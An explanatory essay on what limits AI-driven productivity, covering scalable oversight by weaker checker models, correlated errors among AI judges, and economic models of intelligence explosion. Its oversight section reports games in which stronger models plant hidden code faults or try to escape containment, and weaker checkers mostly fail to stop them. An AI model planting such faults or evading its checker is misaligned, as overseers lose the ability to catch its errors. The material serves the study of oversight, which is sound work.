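When no test can settle whether work is correct, as with the analyst's reports, a firm could have another AI model check it. But the best models often produce the work, so the checker may be a weaker model. Researchers call methods for this kind of checking scalable oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones in four games.

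They rated the models with Elo scores, as chess federations rate players. The chance that the checker wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the opponent's score in that game minus the checker's. With a gap of 400 points, the checker wins one time in 11, or about 9 per cent. The researchers also gave each model a general score based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and worked out how skill at each game rises with general ability. The table shows their estimates for a model 400 points stronger than the checker in general ability.

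| Game | What the checker has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other methods, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. The idea, as in the guest-list puzzle, is that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it once an opponent points it out. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters gained no advantage, which is encouraging, but on another set more capable judges did hardly any better. The method also assumes that the two debaters actually argue against each other, and some false claims may be easier to defend than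 true ones.

The success rates already allow for intermediate supervisors, so that a weak model can check a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one, and so on. Every check has to succeed. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and the rules favour the checker so much that it beats an equally capable opponent ten times out of 11. It would then succeed half the time against a model 400 points stronger. With one intermediate model halfway between them, the chance that both checks succeed is 58 per cent. With three evenly spaced intermediate models, the chance that all four checks succeed is 52 per cent. If the rules don't favour the checker, intermediate models lower the chance of success.

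In all of these games, the stronger model was trying to beat or persuade the checker. An agent that writes company reports mostly makes honest mistakes, which should be easier to catch, so the table doesn't show what share of them a weaker checker would miss. The games are also simple. In Wargames, a language model narrated the simulation and introduced the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12 per cent of the transcripts.

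Weak checkers can also raise false alarms. Information Age reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model than the one that wrote the 722 manuscripts, flagged at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That judgment may be right, but if the result is sound, a firm that relied on this checker would have rejected a major discovery.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

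A firm could avoid the gap in ability by having equally strong models check each other. The danger is that they make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and 10 per cent still get through. Between these extremes,

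share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of AI judges picking the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. By Kish's formula, they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Pairs of one leading model and one small model had an error correlation of only 0.07.

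The table applies these correlations to two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of errors.

| Correlation | Measured among | Errors missed by both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No pair; the ideal case | 10 |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a small one | 16 |
| 0.21 | Small open models | 29 |
| 0.56 | Leading models from three companies | 60 |
| 1 | No pair; the worst case | 100 |

This is why agreement among similar models is weak evidence. If three judges were each right 92 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 98 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93 per cent of the time, only about a point better than one of them alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the models averaged 71 per cent individually and scored 68 per cent by majority vote.

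Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors less alike but doesn't always improve the verdict. A panel of six leading models and five small ones counted as 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the three leading models. But the panel's majority vote was right slightly less often, 91.5 per cent of the time, because the small models were wrong much more often.

Part of the correlation may come from errors in the answer key. If a person labelled the worse answer as the better one, accurate judges would all disagree with the label, and the researchers would count that as a shared error. The small models' correlation barely changed when Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 per cent of the labels at random. This result is less reassuring for the leading models, because they make so few errors that a handful of bad labels could account for a large share of them.

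Other studies also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer, but the developer made little difference among the leading models that Hossain's team tested. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of AI judge. The study could not determine whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the people who had set the standard.

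### Can the firm trust a machine checker?

The most important correlation for the analyst's firm is between the agent that writes a report and the model that checks it. Of the 400 reports her agents write each day, 100 are wrong. As before, a correct report is worth $100 and a wrong one costs $1,000 if the firm relies on it. Suppose a machine checker passes all 300 correct reports and catches 90 of the 100 wrong ones. The firm gains $30,000 from the correct reports and loses $10,000 on the ten wrong ones it misses. Its net gain is $20,000 a day, compared with $1,500 from the reports the analyst can check herself.

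A copy of the model that wrote the reports would probably do worse. If it missed 40 of the 100 errors, the firm would lose $10,000 a day. The firm would break even at 30 misses, so a machine checker doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be worth using. Catalini and colleagues include a large penalty in their theory for blind spots that two machines share, but to say how large it should be, they would need to measure how many errors such a copy misses.

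The analyst can measure the checker's miss rate by reading reports it has passed, at about 100 a week. She should find about three errors in that week if the checker misses 10 per cent, and about 12 if it misses 40 per cent, so a week would probably be enough to tell which rate is closer. Her work wouldn't increase if the firm doubled its number of agents, but she would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either model. If each error cost $100,000, the checker could miss no more than three errors in a thousand, and confirming that would again take her about 150 working days of checks that found no errors.

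## How the limits combine

How much any one limit matters depends on the others, and on whether cheap machine thinking can replace whatever is scarce. For example, a machine checker that catches nine errors in ten would let the analyst's firm use far more of its reports, but it would help little if nobody had told the agents which companies to study, or if most of the reports repeated each other.

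### One plentiful input and one scarce one

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues put at 0.25 for the steps between writing code and releasing software. The usual formula is

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is the plentiful input (here machine thinking) and L is the scarce one, such as hours of human checking or time in a laboratory. The weight a measures how important K is at the start. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so a lower ρ makes it harder to replace one input with the other. At ρ = 0, where the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

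The table shows what happens to output when a is 0.5, L stays at 1 and only K grows.

| Elasticity | K up 10-fold | K up 1,000-fold | K up a millionfold | Unlimited K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | About 250,000 | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.5/K + 0.5). The second term stays at 0.5 however large K gets, so output can at most double. At an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes (0.5√K + 0.5)², which has no upper limit. If L is removed entirely, output falls to zero at an elasticity of 0.5 but is K/4 at an elasticity of 2. At any elasticity above 1, a firm with enough machines can do without people entirely.

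The choice of elasticity of substitution between thinking and other research inputs can determine the conclusion before anyone looks at data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an elasticity of 1 and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research spending. A thousandfold increase in thinking then raises research effort 126-fold, before any loss from duplicated work. With the same weight and an elasticity of 0.5, it raises research effort 3.3-fold.

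### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. They described production as a list of necessary tasks that machines gradually take over. They found that the tasks left to people might hold growth back, but that growth could become explosive if AI took over the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, put numbers on the idea with an elasticity of 0.3. Suppose machines become infinitely good at one group of tasks and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

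(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity and s is the share of the economy's spending that goes on those tasks. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely good programming would raise output by less than 1 per cent. For all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, the gain is a little under a fifth. It would be 50 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and output would more than triple at 0.75.

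These calculations leave out what the displaced workers do next. If machines perform 95 of 100 equally important tasks infinitely well, the formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output at an elasticity of 0.3. But if everyone who used to do those 95 tasks moves to the other five, each of the five gets 20 times as many workers and output rises 72-fold. Jones and Tonetti include this shift in their longer simulations, but not in the quick estimates for software and cognitive work.

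Their best evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. But those computers couldn't read a contract or write a report, so the 25-year trend may be weak evidence about machines that can.

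### Machines that learn the remaining tasks

Weak links hold output back only while they remain weak. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which machines keep taking over tasks, including those that produce ideas. If machines improve at the average historical rate, economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In that case, whether machines ever take over the last 3 per cent of tasks makes no visible difference for 75 years. If every industry's machines improve as fast as the computer industry's have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need a person.

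Critics think even the model's faster scenario is too slow. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives that scenario's growth rate in 2040 as 13 per cent, presumably from a later version of the work, but predicts at least 30 per cent on the grounds that automation will come sooner. Another post, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), objects that the model spreads new ideas equally across all tasks, although companies have a strong incentive to work on whichever task is holding them up. It also objects that the model leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. The post concedes that such changes are far easier to suggest than to build into a model.

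Jones and Tonetti's own history supports part of this reply. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later growth in productivity. Most of that growth therefore came from people continuing to hand tasks to machines. The estimate is shaky, because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines were doing in which year. With half the rate of automation, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

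Changing the list of tasks doesn't always help either, because adding a new task can lower output when every task is necessary. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by modelling new methods for old tasks instead. A farmer still tills the soil, for example, but with a satellite-guided tractor instead of an ox. The analyst's firm gained a new task when it adopted agents, because somebody now has to check 400 machine-written reports a day. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives another example of work that remains for people, who still decide which matrix to invert even though a computer can do the inversion very quickly.

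### Research that gets harder

The amount of thinking needed for each research advance also rises. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) concludes that they are, in every industry it examines. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Jones and Tonetti take their research parameters from that work. In the feedback equation, their values correspond to λ = 1 and φ = −2, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort divided by the cube of the technology level. Each time technology doubles, research effort must rise eightfold to keep it growing at the same rate. This rules out Romer's assumption that a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, but not the composition argument, in which machines supply the extra effort.

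*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that past studies also find that progress in AI algorithms would slow without growing inputs. The hope for faster growth therefore depends on AI systems doing the research, but their contribution is limited if research also needs something they can't supply.

### Researchers and computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If thinking can't replace those tests, a million extra researchers sharing the same chips would soon run out of useful work.

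Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 (27 firm-years in all). Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The firms responded by buying so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as expected if computing power can replace researchers. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

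They next assumed that a researcher needs tests close to the size of the company's largest models, which keep growing. The cost of one such test rose faster than wages, yet the firms still spent a growing share of their money on tests, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra tests.

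The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. This implies that a firm can run the same number of full-size tests every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In their theory, the condition for explosive growth depends on the elasticity. If it is above 1, λ + φ must exceed 1, as in the feedback argument. If it is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1, in which case a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to set off an explosion.

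A ceiling can still be very high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times, enough to fit a decade of progress into four months.

### Whether better software makes tests cheaper

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI progress with fixed computing power for experiments, while the amount of thinking rises in step with software quality. Forethought's earlier report, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that fixed hardware needn't stop the acceleration, because better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient.

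If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips, neither input becomes scarcer relative to the other. The elasticity then hardly matters, and the threshold is again λ + φ > 1.

Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips if small experiments predict full-size results well enough. Suppose a company has enough chips to test an idea three times at full size. Better algorithms make the tests more informative, but they improve the full-size model just as much, so the company still has chips for only three tests. Whitfill and Wu make this point about their second version. Researchers could avoid this limit by learning to predict large models from small ones, though they would have to keep getting better at it as the models grew.

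*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) presents evidence for the pessimistic side. It found that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, likewise found that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. This may partly be a matter of choice, since companies expected to have more chips every year and so had little reason to look for methods that work best on a small number.

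Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. A company could collect better data by giving its research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of the extra staff, or asking managers how much faster they would go with twice as many people or chips.

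### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI is already improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research gained per capability point × capability points gained from better algorithms

The feedback sustains itself if the product is above 1. The return to research is set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures capability by combining scores from many tests. For the feedback to continue, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15 per cent.

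To see how close AI companies are to the threshold of 15 per cent per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models that are 16 points apart, one from February 2025 and one from 2026. Early tools gave engineers no clear benefit. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The engineers' estimate is probably too high, so the true figure may be further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing.

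Their conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. Using that estimate and leaving the other inputs unchanged roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would already exceed. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

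The same uncertainty dominates *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which divides AI research into tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between them. Simpler models treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the researcher who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model requires two kinds of progress. AI must learn to do more of the tasks, or the remaining human ones will limit the pace of research. It must also do each task with less computation, or a fixed stock of chips will not be enough to do them all.

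With compute and staff fixed, progress in both areas is fast enough for an explosion in 49 per cent of the simulations. Efficiency improves more slowly than the other area in 80 per cent of them, and knowing its true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. The 49 per cent figure is probably too high as an overall forecast because the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

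*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be fast without feeding on itself, and that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues add that a real acceleration might be confined to work that machines can easily check. The acceleration could also stall if AI sped up only some steps of a computation, as Amdahl's law implies.

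### Experiments outside the computer

A new drug or battery takes longer to test than a new algorithm. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated its own research. But how soon anyone could then build a particular technology depends on how difficult it is, and hardly anyone has tried to work this out. The newsletter identifies only one public attempt, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

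Other work may be much slower. Suppose a laboratory needs five rounds of tests to develop a long-lasting battery, and each round takes a year because the batteries have to age. Even with instant analysis between rounds, the testing would take five years. With better thinking, the laboratory could choose designs more carefully, so that two rounds are enough, or find an early sign of wear that appears after a month. In both cases thinking replaces some of the experiments. The laboratory would still have to run a few batteries for the full year to check whether the early sign reliably predicts later wear.

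### A thousand times more machine capacity

The investment firm needs no laboratory, so its output depends on four things: how much the agents write, how much of it is distinct, how many useful questions people set and how many findings they check. The agents now write 400 reports a day, with 40 distinct findings. Suppose the analyst's manager can set 50 useful questions a day, each leading to one finding, and she checks 20 reports on different findings. If more of one input can't make up for too little of another, output is the smallest of these numbers, 20 checked findings a day.

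Now the agents' capacity grows 1,000-fold. Over the same period, the firm mixes models and sources, which cuts the correlation between reports to a thirtieth of its earlier value. Kish's formula then gives 1,326 distinct findings. Agents that remember earlier instructions let the manager set ten times as many questions, and a machine checker lets the analyst deal with ten times as many findings. Each later row of the table shows the result of improving one more input.

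| Change | Reports written | Distinct findings | Questions set | Findings checked | Output | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 20 | Checking |
| Machines up 1,000-fold, the rest by less | 400,000 | 1,326 | 500 | 200 | 200 | Checking |
| Checking up another 10-fold | 400,000 | 1,326 | 500 | 2,000 | 500 | Direction |
| Direction up another 10-fold | 400,000 | 1,326 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,326 | Coordination |
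| Correlation cut by another 10-fold | 400,000 | 12,872 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Checking |

A thousandfold increase in machine capacity comes with only a tenfold increase in output. The firm could have had those 200 findings without any extra writing capacity, because 400 reports with the lower correlation would already contain 308 distinct findings. The extra capacity starts to matter in the third row, where it raises output from 308 to 500, and matters more in the fourth, where it raises output from 308 to 1,326. Doubling the number of reports again would add only about two findings a day.

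The firm may be able to use machine capacity in place of some of the scarce inputs. The following estimates treat those inputs as a single input that has grown tenfold, with the same weight as machine capacity in the elasticity formula. If neither can replace the other, output grows tenfold, as in the second row. It grows about 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 100-fold at 1 and 300-fold at 2.

An elasticity of 2 is a demanding assumption. It would require the agents to choose good questions and catch each other's mistakes so well that the firm would still produce 250 times its original output on a day when the analyst and her manager both stayed home.
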